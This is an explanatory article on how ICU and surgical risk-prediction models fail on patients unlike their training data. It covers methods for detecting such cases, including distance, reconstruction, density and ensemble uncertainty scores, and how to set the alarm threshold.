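# Detecting unfamiliar patients and falling back safely: AI monitoring in intensive care and surgery

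## What goes wrong when a monitoring model meets an unfamiliar patient?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats people whose organs are failing or may soon fail, and its staff measure patients more often than staff anywhere else in a hospital. Ordinary bedside monitors sound an alarm when one reading crosses a limit, such as a heart rate above 130 beats a minute. A predictive monitor combines dozens of readings to estimate how likely a particular bad event is in the next few hours, so that staff can act before it happens. Developers build the models behind these monitors with machine learning, in which a program adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs fit what happened to thousands of past patients, whose records form the training data. Some operating rooms use monitors of the same kind to predict events minutes ahead.

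Much of this work concerns sepsis, which *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* define as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". *Sepsis Definitions* (2017) quotes the doctors who developed that definition acknowledging that no single test or sign identifies a septic patient. Clinicians and software therefore have to infer sepsis from a pattern of signs and test results.

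### One patient, hour by hour

In this invented example, a 67-year-old woman arrives in the intensive care unit at eight in the morning after bowel surgery. Her monitor works like the sepsis models that Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues describe in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, which take 52 inputs. Age, sex, height and weight are fixed. The other 48 change during the stay: seven vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, 39 laboratory values, the oxygen she is breathing and her urine output. (Some other models also read waveforms, the continuous traces of heartbeat or arterial pressure.) Every hour the model returns a risk score, here the probability that sepsis will begin within six hours.

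Nurses can read her heart rate at any moment, but they may test her blood only a few times a day for lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen. Each of the 52 slots must hold a number, so the software carries the last lactate value forward, or inserts the average of the training patients if she has had no test yet. It also sets a flag to mark the value as filled in. At ten o'clock her score is 3%. By two in the afternoon her heart rate has climbed, her urine output has dropped, and the score is 9%. At four a new lactate result arrives and the score jumps to 17%. This is above the hospital's threshold of 15%, so an alarm goes to her nurse.

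That threshold may look low because sepsis is uncommon in any given six hours. After Rockenschaub and colleagues calibrated their models (adjusted them so that about 10% of cases with a score of 10% develop the condition), almost no sepsis score exceeded 25%.

Three measures describe how well such a monitor works. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alarm sounds. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and it does not depend on the alarm threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

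PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. Rockenschaub and colleagues counted sepsis in 5.2% of eligible stays. Suppose a monitor detects sepsis in 80% of those stays and raises a false alarm in 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 stays, it would produce about 42 correct alarms and 95 false ones, a PPV of about 30%. The same monitor would have a PPV of 26% at the Dutch hospital in their data, where the sepsis rate was 4.2%, and 36% at the Swiss one, where the rate was 6.6%, even if its sensitivity and AUROC were identical at both.

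### Why the number still looks confident

A trained model turns any 52 numbers into one number between 0 and 1, and no output means "no basis for an answer". Training fits the model only to the training patients, so its output for patients unlike them is just a by-product of that fit.

Suppose a toy model computes the log-odds of sepsis as −3 plus 0.4 times the lactate in millimoles per liter. A lactate of 2 gives a risk of 10%. If the laboratory switches to reporting in milligrams per deciliter, the same blood sample reads 18 and the model returns a risk of 98.5%. A simple check for impossible values would not catch the error, because a patient in severe shock can have a lactate of 18 millimoles per liter.

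Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, point out that a linear model can make extreme predictions outside the range of its training data, while a model built from decision trees returns a constant there. If the last branch in a tree is "lactate above 4", then 5, 18 and 180 all get the same score. This is more cautious, but nobody can tell from the score that the value is unusual.

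*Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) looked at four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 and found that none had a mechanism for withholding an uncertain answer. Displaying 98.5% without any indication of uncertainty also invites automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of one's own assessment.

### Four sources of unfamiliarity

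A case is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or pattern of data than the training examples. The difference is large in far-OOD cases and subtle in near-OOD cases. Distribution shift is the broader term for a change between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

A patient may be unfamiliar because similar patients were rare in the model's training data. For example, a two-year-old might spend a night in an adult unit while waiting for a transfer. A heart rate of 130 is unremarkable at that age but alarming in a 67-year-old. Londschien and colleagues trained models on six large, mostly adult databases and tested them at a Chinese children's hospital on predicting creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, a day ahead. A model trained from scratch on fewer than 100 of the hospital's own patients did as well as the models trained on the large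 databases. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that a type of patient can be common at one site and rare at another.

A monitoring model can also fail on an ordinary patient when a measurement is wrong or missing. A pressure sensor that slips 20 centimeters below the heart reads about 15 mmHg too high, so a dangerous mean pressure of 58 appears as a normal 73. Missing measurements also do harm, and how much depends on when they occur. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) tested models that predict death from the first 48 hours of a stay by deleting the last 12 hours of measurements. Compared with deleting the same number at random, this raised the log loss (an error score that penalizes confident wrong answers most) by 0.007 in a model that used only the values and their trends, and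 by 0.032 in a model that also used the timing and frequency of measurements. By comparison, adding trends to the latest values had improved the score by 0.014.

The third source is another hospital's practice. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared what models learned from ICU records in Dresden and in Boston. Dresden staff, it seems, record 21% oxygen for patients who are breathing room air, which lowers the average and makes a low value typical of people who need no ventilator. The Dresden models linked low oxygen fractions to a lower risk of death, while the Boston models linked them to a higher one. If a Boston model is given a Dresden patient's record, an entry that means "breathing unaided" therefore raises the predicted risk. Coma scores raise a similar problem, because hospitals differ in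 how they score sedated patients, and the lowest possible score was more frequent in Dresden. Heart rate and blood carbon dioxide had much the same meaning in both places.

Decisions about whether to measure something also reflect hospital practice. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders particular tests, and a model can learn to detect the orders instead of the disease. Pike found that using the timing and frequency of measurements improved predictions at the Boston hospital that supplied the training data but gave no clear benefit at 204 other hospitals. When Pike trained on the other hospitals and tested in Boston, the benefit remained, which suggests that the problem is learning from one hospital's habits rather than using this kind of information.

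Finally, conditions within the same hospital change over time. The Boston hospital replaced its ICU record system in 2008. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) lists equipment, staffing and protocols among the things that change. During the pandemic, the patients changed fast enough to set off a surge of sepsis alerts. The definition of the condition being predicted can also change. The 1992 definition of sepsis required an infection plus signs of inflammation throughout the body, whereas the 2016 definition requires failing organs. A model trained on the older labels therefore predicts a different condition from the one now called sepsis.

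These sources overlap at the bedside, and a statistical sign of shift often doesn't show which one caused it. The remedies are very different, since someone can re-level a pressure sensor in a minute, but a change in recording practice may require retraining the model.

### How much ICU models lose at a new hospital

The most systematic measurement comes from Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction*, the published version of the study that supplied the 52-input monitor above. They put 334,812 ICU stays from four databases into a common format: one hospital in Amsterdam, one in Switzerland, one in Boston, and eICU, a collection from 208 US hospitals. They then trained models for death, acute kidney injury and sepsis on each database and tested them on the others. The AUROC fell at new hospitals,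 sometimes by as much as 0.200. Kidney injury, predicted up to six hours ahead, produced the widest spread. These are the AUROCs for one of the three network types they tried:

| Training data | Tested in Amsterdam | Tested in Switzerland | Tested in eICU | Tested in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.766 |
| Switzerland | 0.704 | 0.826 | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| eICU | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.875 | 0.848 |
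| Boston | 0.884 | 0.709 | 0.842 | 0.876 |
| The other three combined | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |

The Amsterdam model drops from 0.885 at home to 0.675 in eICU, losing more than half of its advantage over random guessing. The American patients are not inherently harder to predict, since a model trained on eICU reaches 0.875 there. Yet the Boston model shows no drop in Amsterdam. The size of the drop therefore varies from one move to another, and a hospital that buys a model cannot predict its own drop from another hospital's.

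Training on combined databases helped, and the resulting models were often about as good as the best single-source model, although they frequently overestimated risk. Five training methods designed to make models transfer better gave no consistent gain. The Swiss and eICU data lacked usable results from microbiological cultures, so the researchers inferred infection there from antibiotics alone. Part of any drop in performance on sepsis may therefore reflect a difference in how sepsis was labelled.

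Across the wider literature, the average loss is smaller. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub et al., 2025), a systematic review, found 572 studies that predicted deterioration in adult ICU patients from routine data. Only 84 had tested their model on stored data from another hospital. In those, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391.

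That average probably makes the models look better than they are. Teams that test at other hospitals may have built more robust models to begin with. When AUROC rises at a new hospital, it is usually because the patients there were easier to tell apart, which can hide a real loss in performance. A model can also get worse in ways that matter in practice without a large change in AUROC. In a 2019 sepsis competition, AUROC dropped only mildly at a new hospital, but on a measure that rewarded timely warnings, the predictions there scored worse than making none at all.

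More recent work has not removed the problem. The performance of Bohlen and colleagues' models for predicting death fell by between 0.061 and 0.115 when they were moved between Dresden and Boston, with plain logistic regression losing the least and a neural network the most. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (2025) presents ICareFM, a single large model for many ICU tasks, trained on 650,000 stays. It beat conventional models at hospitals outside its training data, but this doesn't show how much performance ICareFM itself loses at a new hospital. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* describes substantial losses between institutions as routine for models of this type. According to *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025), three Dutch hospitals that use a readmission model in daily care avoid the problem by training it separately on each hospital's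 own records, which takes considerable time and money.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as ambiguous

All of these are averages over a hospital, so a nurse cannot use them to tell which of tonight's scores to distrust. The score itself is also a poor guide, because there are two quite different reasons to doubt it.

If the training data include several hundred patients very like the 67-year-old woman, and half of them developed sepsis, then a score of 50% is correct. Her case is ambiguous because of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or chance in the data and would remain even with more training examples. The two-year-old is unfamiliar, so the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from having too few similar cases to learn from. The model could give the child a score of 3%, 50% or 97%, and the score would not mean much.

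Kompa and colleagues showed that a risk estimate further from 50% can be the less certain one. They resampled a heart disease dataset 1,000 times, trained a simple model on each version, and compared the risks that the 1,000 models predicted for two patients. The first had an average risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points; the second had 65%, with 15.3. A rule that flags scores near 50% as uncertain would pick out the first patient, even though the second patient's estimate depends more on which records happened to be in the training set. A deep ensemble applies a similar idea to neural networks. Developers train several networks separately on one task and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

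Other methods use only the model's inputs, not its prediction. They compute a novelty score, which measures how much a case differs from the training data, and flag the case when the score passes a threshold. Conformal prediction compares a new case with stored reference cases to bound the rate of a specified type of error. Its guarantee requires exchangeability, the assumption that the new and reference cases could equally well have come in any order. This assumption can fail when the model is moved to another hospital.

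For the ambiguous patient, the sensible response is to keep the score and act on it as a real 50%, by watching her more closely or ordering a test that might settle the matter. For the unfamiliar patient, the model should abstain (withhold its prediction), and someone should check the sensors and examine the child. A model may also abstain when an answer is too uncertain, so staff need to know whether it abstained for that reason or because the patient is unfamiliar. The sepsis model COMPOSER labels the cases on which it abstains "indeterminate". The fallback is whatever the system or the staff do after the model abstains. The answer rate is the share of cases that still get a prediction. Any claim about accuracy has to include the answer rate, since a model can make fewer errors by answering for fewer patients.

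## How can software tell that a patient is unlike its training data?

To detect unfamiliar patients, a program computes a novelty score s(x) for a patient with data x and flags the patient if s(x) reaches a threshold λ. Some methods compute s from the patient's measurements alone. Others examine the predictor, the model that produces the risk score, for signs that its answer is unreliable. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 methods on intensive care records, many of them variations on the ones below.

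All of these methods need each patient's record as a fixed-length row of numbers. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) built these rows from the first 48 hours of each ICU stay. For each clinical variable, they calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements over the whole period and over its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%, which gave 588 numbers per patient. They rescaled each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and filled gaps with the average.

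Filling gaps with the average can make a patient with no blood tests at all look more typical than one with slightly abnormal results. Only the counts of measurements, which would be zero, show that anything is missing.

### Distance from the training patients

The obvious check, flagging any reading outside its usual range, misses patients whose readings are each fairly ordinary but rarely occur together.

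An invented example has two inputs, blood pressure and lactate, both measured in standard deviations from the training average. The two have a correlation of −0.6 among the training patients, so people with low pressure tend to have high lactate. Patient A's pressure is 1.5 standard deviations above average and their lactate is 2 above. Patient B has the same lactate, but their pressure is 1.5 standard deviations below average. A check that looks at each reading separately treats the two patients alike.

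The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the list of training averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each input varies and how each pair varies together. For two standardized inputs a and b with correlation r, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

For patient A, D² is (2.25 + 3.6 + 4) / 0.64 = 15.4. For patient B, it is (2.25 − 3.6 + 4) / 0.64 = 4.1. If the training data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 99% of patients have a D² below 9.21, so the program flags A and passes B. About one training patient in eight is at least as unusual as B, but only about one in 2,200 is at least as unusual as A.

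Patient B is probably in shock, which is dangerous but common in intensive care. Patient A's pressure sensor might have slipped below the heart, or the patient might be receiving adrenaline, which can raise both readings. The distance is the same whichever explanation is correct.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this distance inside image classifiers. The last layer before a neural network's output holds a list of numbers, called features, that summarize the input for the task. The method computes the average features of each class (for a sepsis model, patients with and without sepsis) and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes. A new case's novelty score is its squared distance to the nearest class average. The class labels may not matter much, since *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance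 Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that one bell curve fitted to all the training data worked almost as well.

However, a single bell curve can fit the training data badly. Suppose half of a unit's training patients have a body temperature near 33°C, because staff cooled them after cardiac arrest, and the other half are near 37°C. A patient at the average, 35°C, has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though no training patient had a temperature near that.

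Measuring the distance to actual training cases avoids the problem. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first pass all the training cases through the network and store their features, rescaled so that each list has length 1. They treat a new case in the same way, compute its distance to every stored case, and sort the distances. The k-th smallest is the novelty score:

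s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z stands for the new case's features and z₍ₖ₎ for those of its k-th nearest neighbor.

The choice of k affects which patients look familiar. With k = 1, a single outlier in the training data is enough to make similar patients look familiar. With k = 50, a patient with a condition that only 30 training patients had will tend to look unfamiliar, because the fiftieth neighbor must come from outside that group. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for an image dataset with ten classes and k = 200 for one with a hundred.

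They also ran a statistical test, which showed that the features did not follow bell curves. On the ten-class images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, their method also accepted 29% of unfamiliar ones, against 38% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. But the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five sets of unfamiliar images and much worse on the other two. So the better method depends on what kind of unfamiliar case turns up, which a hospital cannot know in advance.

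### Reconstruction and probability

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Developers train it on familiar patients to make the reconstruction error as small as possible. The same error then serves as the novelty score:

s(x) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

where xⱼ is the patient's value for input j and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value. Compression is possible only because the inputs are related, so the network has to exploit relationships that hold among the training patients. It tends to rebuild a patient badly when those relationships break down.

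In the example with pressure and lactate, the simplest autoencoder keeps one number, the patient's position along a line on which lactate rises as pressure falls. It rebuilds patient B, at (−1.5, 2), as (−1.75, 1.75), with an error of 0.125. It rebuilds patient A, at (1.5, 2), as (−0.25, 0.25), which is close to the average patient, with an error of 6.1.

This version can't detect extreme patients who lie on the line. A patient whose pressure is 6 standard deviations below average and whose lactate is 6 above lies exactly on it, so the reconstruction error is zero, even though the squared Mahalanobis distance is 45. Real autoencoders keep more numbers and can follow curves, but a low reconstruction error still doesn't guarantee that the training data included a similar patient.

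The error has the practical advantage that it can be broken down by input, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) points out. If most of the error comes from the blood pressure, a nurse knows to check the pressure line first. For methods without such a breakdown, the paper suggests SHAP, a technique that divides a model's output among its inputs.

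A density model estimates p(x), how probable a set of measurements is among patients like those in the training data. The novelty score is −log p(x), which is large for improbable patients. The Mahalanobis distance is a special case, because for a bell curve −log p(x) equals half of D² plus a constant. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) also uses a bell curve, but assumes that patients vary mainly along a few directions, with a little noise in all the others. A normalizing flow is more flexible. It passes the data through a series of reversible steps that turn them into a standard bell curve, and computes

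log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

where z is the transformed patient, p(z) is its probability density under the standard bell curve, and the last term corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the data around x.

Zadorozhny and colleagues advise hospitals to use density models rather than the predictor's own uncertainty, although later results on intensive care data are more mixed. They warn that many density models handle categories such as admission type poorly, and that some work well with a few inputs but rapidly get worse as the number grows. They also warn that patients with a rare outcome can look unfamiliar because the training data contain few of them. This is a serious problem in intensive care, where the patients most likely to die often have the most extreme measurements, so a monitor might withhold its prediction when staff most need a warning.

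*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. Deciding whether a patient comes from a different population requires comparing p(x) with p(x | unfamiliar), the probability of the patient's data in that other population, and a density model supplies only p(x). In the paper's example, familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one centered on 2. Scoring each value by its true density under the first curve gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong model centered far below 0 reaches 0.92 because it ranks larger values as more unfamiliar. The correct model does worse because it also flags low values, which are rare but not a sign of the other population.

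### Why a real oddity can disappear in the total

Adding more inputs can hide an unusual patient. Suppose the monitor has 52 inputs, and the 50 besides pressure and lactate are unrelated to those two and to one another. A typical patient's squared Mahalanobis distance is then about 52, since the average is 1 per input, and the 99% limit is about 79. If patient A is ordinary in the other 50 inputs, the total is about 50 + 15.4 = 65.4. The program no longer flags the patient, even though the combination of pressure and lactate is as odd as before, because the limit now has to allow for ordinary variation in the other 50 inputs.

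Li and colleagues measured this effect in image classifiers. Keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions that helped detect one kind made others harder to detect. A hospital could choose inputs suited to detecting children or slipped sensors, but those inputs might not help detect a new disease.

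Using the predictor's features instead of the raw measurements reduces the number of inputs, but training may discard information that doesn't help with the prediction. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a sepsis model trained on adults might discard height because it adds little to the prediction. A two-year-old could then have much the same features as a small adult with a fast heart rate, and no distance computed from those features would distinguish them.

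### Reading the predictor's output

The cheapest method needs only the prediction itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, take the highest probability that a model gives to any class and treat a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar case. The novelty score is

s(x) = 1 − max p(y | x)

where the maximum is over the possible classes y. The probability is misleading if taken at face value. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned its preferred digit an average probability of 91%. Yet real digits usually got even higher values, so the score still ranked noise and digits correctly 90% of the time.

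This works much less well for a sepsis monitor, which has only two classes. The 67-year-old woman with a risk of 17% has a highest class probability of 83%. If the model gives the two-year-old a risk of 3%, the child's highest class probability is 97%, so the child looks more familiar. Calibrated sepsis scores rarely come near 50%, so the highest class probability is 1 minus the sepsis risk for practically every patient. A program that flags low values will therefore flag the patients at highest risk of sepsis, whether they are familiar or not.

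Scores based on a model's output mix two kinds of uncertainty, and adding more classes would not fix this. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the case belongs to the training population. A photograph of two objects, for example, is hard to label but familiar. When they compared such photographs with unfamiliar ones, output-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

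The energy score uses the same outputs before the network converts them into probabilities. These raw outputs, called logits, can be any number, and the conversion keeps only the differences between them. Logits of 10 and 5 give the first class a probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 3 and −2. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the overall level by computing

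E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) / T)

where fᵢ is the logit for class i and T is a constant, usually 1. The energies of the two cases above are about −10 and −3, and the higher energy counts as less familiar. In a real example from their work, a familiar and an unfamiliar image had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Training lowers the energy of the training cases, so a high energy can suggest an unfamiliar patient. But many clinical models have only one output, the log-odds of the event. Their energy score can't capture an overall level across several outputs, so it only ranks patients by predicted risk.

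### Asking the same question several times

Other methods compare several answers for the same patient. Monte Carlo dropout gets them from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on and run the same input through the network T times, with different units switched off each time. For a risk score, the average and the spread are

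p̄ = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ  and  variance = (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)²

If 100 runs on the 67-year-old woman all give risks between 15% and 19%, her predicted risk barely depends on which units are active. A range of 2% to 60% for the child would mean that the child's predicted risk depends heavily on which units are active.

Gal and Ghahramani proved that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over many possible models and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. It needs no retraining if the network already uses dropout, which probably helps explain its popularity. In *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (2022), Loftus, Shickel and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that the procedure was the most common way to measure uncertainty in medical imaging. Only six of the 30 studies used data other than images, so its popularity is weak evidence that it suits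 vital signs and blood tests. The spread also depends on how many units the developer chooses to switch off, so the same spread can mean different things in different models.

A deep ensemble instead trains several separate networks and averages their predicted probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks by default. Each network uses the complete training set but starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different order. Training each network on its own random resample of the data would also make them differ, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and the networks performed worse in the paper's experiments.

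Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, but the networks can arrive at quite different solutions. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) cites work suggesting that methods like Monte Carlo dropout tend to explore only variations on a single solution.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

An average risk of 50% can arise in two ways. The networks may all return 50%, or half of them may return 5% and the other half 95%. In the first case the patient looks ambiguous, and in the second the networks have learned different rules that happen to conflict for this patient. A standard calculation, which Ulmer and Cinà set out, separates the two using entropy, a measure of how uncertain a probability is. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

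H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when p is 50% and falls to 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. For an ensemble of K networks with predictions p₁ to p_K and average p̄, the calculation is

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which represents the aleatoric part. The remaining term, I, is the mutual information, which represents the epistemic part and measures how much the networks disagree.

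| Predictions | Average risk | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All networks at 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half at 5%, half at 95% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All networks at 5% | 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

A score based on total uncertainty rates the first two patients the same, while a score based on the epistemic part flags only the second. The method can also be used with models other than neural networks. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) applies such measures to ensembles of decision trees and finds that entropy seems better suited than variance to detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) cases.

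The third row shows the weakness of this measure. If all the networks give the two-year-old a risk of 5%, the epistemic uncertainty is zero, however few children the training data contained. Although disagreement shows that the training data did not determine the answer, the networks may agree only because they all make the same mistake.

Li and colleagues argue that more training data can make unfamiliar cases harder to detect. With unlimited records of adults, a Bayesian model would have no uncertainty left about its parameters, and so no epistemic uncertainty about any patient, including children. When they trained a classifier on increasing numbers of pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, it became worse at detecting other kinds of images. But they trained only a single linear layer on top of fixed features, and enough familiar data can completely determine such a layer. Training data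 constrains a deep network less in regions it doesn't cover, so the predictions of a deep ensemble's members may still differ there. The experiment shows that the problem can happen, but it doesn't measure how severe it is for the ensembles that hospitals would use.

### Why networks can grow more confident far from their data

In many networks, the predicted probability moves further from 50% as a patient becomes less like those in the training data, because of how the networks compute. Most use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible patients into a finite number of regions, and within each region the log-odds follow a straight-line formula.

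Suppose someone keeps increasing one patient's lactate while leaving everything else the same. Because the number of regions is finite, the patient eventually enters a last one and stays there. From then on,

log-odds = a + b × lactate

for some fixed a and b. Unless b is exactly zero, the log-odds grow without limit in one direction, and the probability approaches 0% or 100%. The toy sepsis model that misread the laboratory's change of units is a case with just one region.

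Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the general result that, for almost any input, multiplying all its values by a large enough factor brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%. The main condition, which almost always holds, is that no two classes have the same slopes within a region. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides the logits by a constant, cannot prevent this, because a rising line still rises after its slope is divided by a constant.

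Ulmer and Cinà extended the result to changes in a single input and to groups of networks. Far from the training data, the highest class probability, variance, entropy and mutual information all settle at fixed values, for both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. In an ensemble of five, each network's predicted probability typically ends up near 0% or 100%. If the networks split three to two, the epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.97 bits, which would raise a flag, but if they all agree, it is zero. Agreement is quite plausible for lactate, because all five networks learned from patients in whom higher lactate went with more sepsis.

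Ulmer and colleagues had observed the effect in ICU records before the proof appeared. They trained models to predict death in hospital, then multiplied one randomly chosen input out of 588 by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in all the test patients, and repeated this with 100 different inputs. As the corruption grew, most scores based on the predictor became worse at detecting it and ended up well below an AUROC of 0.5, which means that the corrupted records usually looked more familiar than the originals. The autoencoder and PPCA did not have this problem. Two predictor-based methods also avoided it. One was an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ, which slightly reduces its accuracy. The other was a Bayesian network that predicted death too poorly to be useful, with an AUROC of about 0.62 against 0.85 for ordinary networks.

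These results mainly concern gross errors. Heart rates have a physical limit, and a simple range check catches a value 10,000 times too large. The two-year-old's heart rate of 130 is well within the adult range, so a theorem about extreme values barely applies to that case.

Developers can also change the network or how it is trained. Hein and colleagues showed that a radial basis function network, whose output depends on the distance to stored training cases, returns nearly equal probabilities for all classes far from its training data. For ordinary networks, they added noise images during training and penalized confident answers on those images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability is designed to dominate the others far from the training data.

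Training on examples of unfamiliar cases is less dependable. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. In another experiment, they trained a network to give low confidence on a large set of outside images, and its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. Hospitals usually want a model to keep working when patients differ slightly from the training data, so this loss of accuracy would be a serious drawback even if the model became better at flagging unfamiliar patients.

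### Setting the threshold

Before a novelty score can be used at the bedside, it needs a threshold above which a patient is flagged as unfamiliar. Developers usually set the threshold using only familiar patients. They compute the score for each one, sort the results from lowest to highest, and choose the value that a small share exceed. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold for the nearest-neighbor distance at position n × (1 − α) in the sorted list, where n is the number of reference cases and α is the accepted false-flag rate. With 10,000 cases and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th distance.

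The reference patients should not be the ones that developers used to fit the score, since those will tend to look too familiar. The rule fixes how often the program flags familiar patients, but not how many unfamiliar ones it misses. Developers can estimate how many it misses only by testing on groups that they have thought of. Conformal prediction uses the same ranking of reference cases and gives the precise conditions under which the false-flag rate will hold.

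A flag means only that the patient is unlike the training data, and the prediction may still be right. For example, the model from Boston showed no loss of AUROC in Amsterdam. A sensitive detector might still flag most Dutch patients because staff there record data differently, and a program that withheld every flagged prediction would then make a working model mostly unusable.

False flags can also outnumber correct ones when unfamiliar patients are rare. Suppose that 2% of patient-hours are unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 patient-hours, the detector flags 19 of the 20 unfamiliar hours and 49 of the 980 familiar ones, so only 19 of its 68 flags, or about 28%, are correct. A unit with 20 beds and hourly predictions would get about 33 flags a day, of which 24 would be false. These may involve far fewer than 33 patients, because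 a patient flagged in one hour will often be flagged again in the next.

The AUROC does not reflect this. The detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar patients follow bell curves of equal width. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the share of flags that are correct across all thresholds. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes this measure as particularly informative when OOD cases are rare. Random guessing would score only about 0.02 on it in this example, compared with an AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate.

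Raising the threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct, but the detector misses more unfamiliar patients. With the same two bell curves, if the threshold is set to wrongly flag only 1% of familiar hours, about 63% of flags are correct, and the detector misses one in six unfamiliar hours instead of one in 20.

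## How well do these methods work on intensive care data?

Researchers can't list every way a future patient might be unfamiliar, so they test detectors on a known group of patients kept out of the training data. They mix this group with ordinary test patients and measure how well the novelty score separates the two, usually by AUROC with the unfamiliar patients as the positive cases. All of these studies use stored records, so they can show whether a detector would have flagged certain patients, but not whether the flags would have changed their care.

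### Early tests with left-out groups

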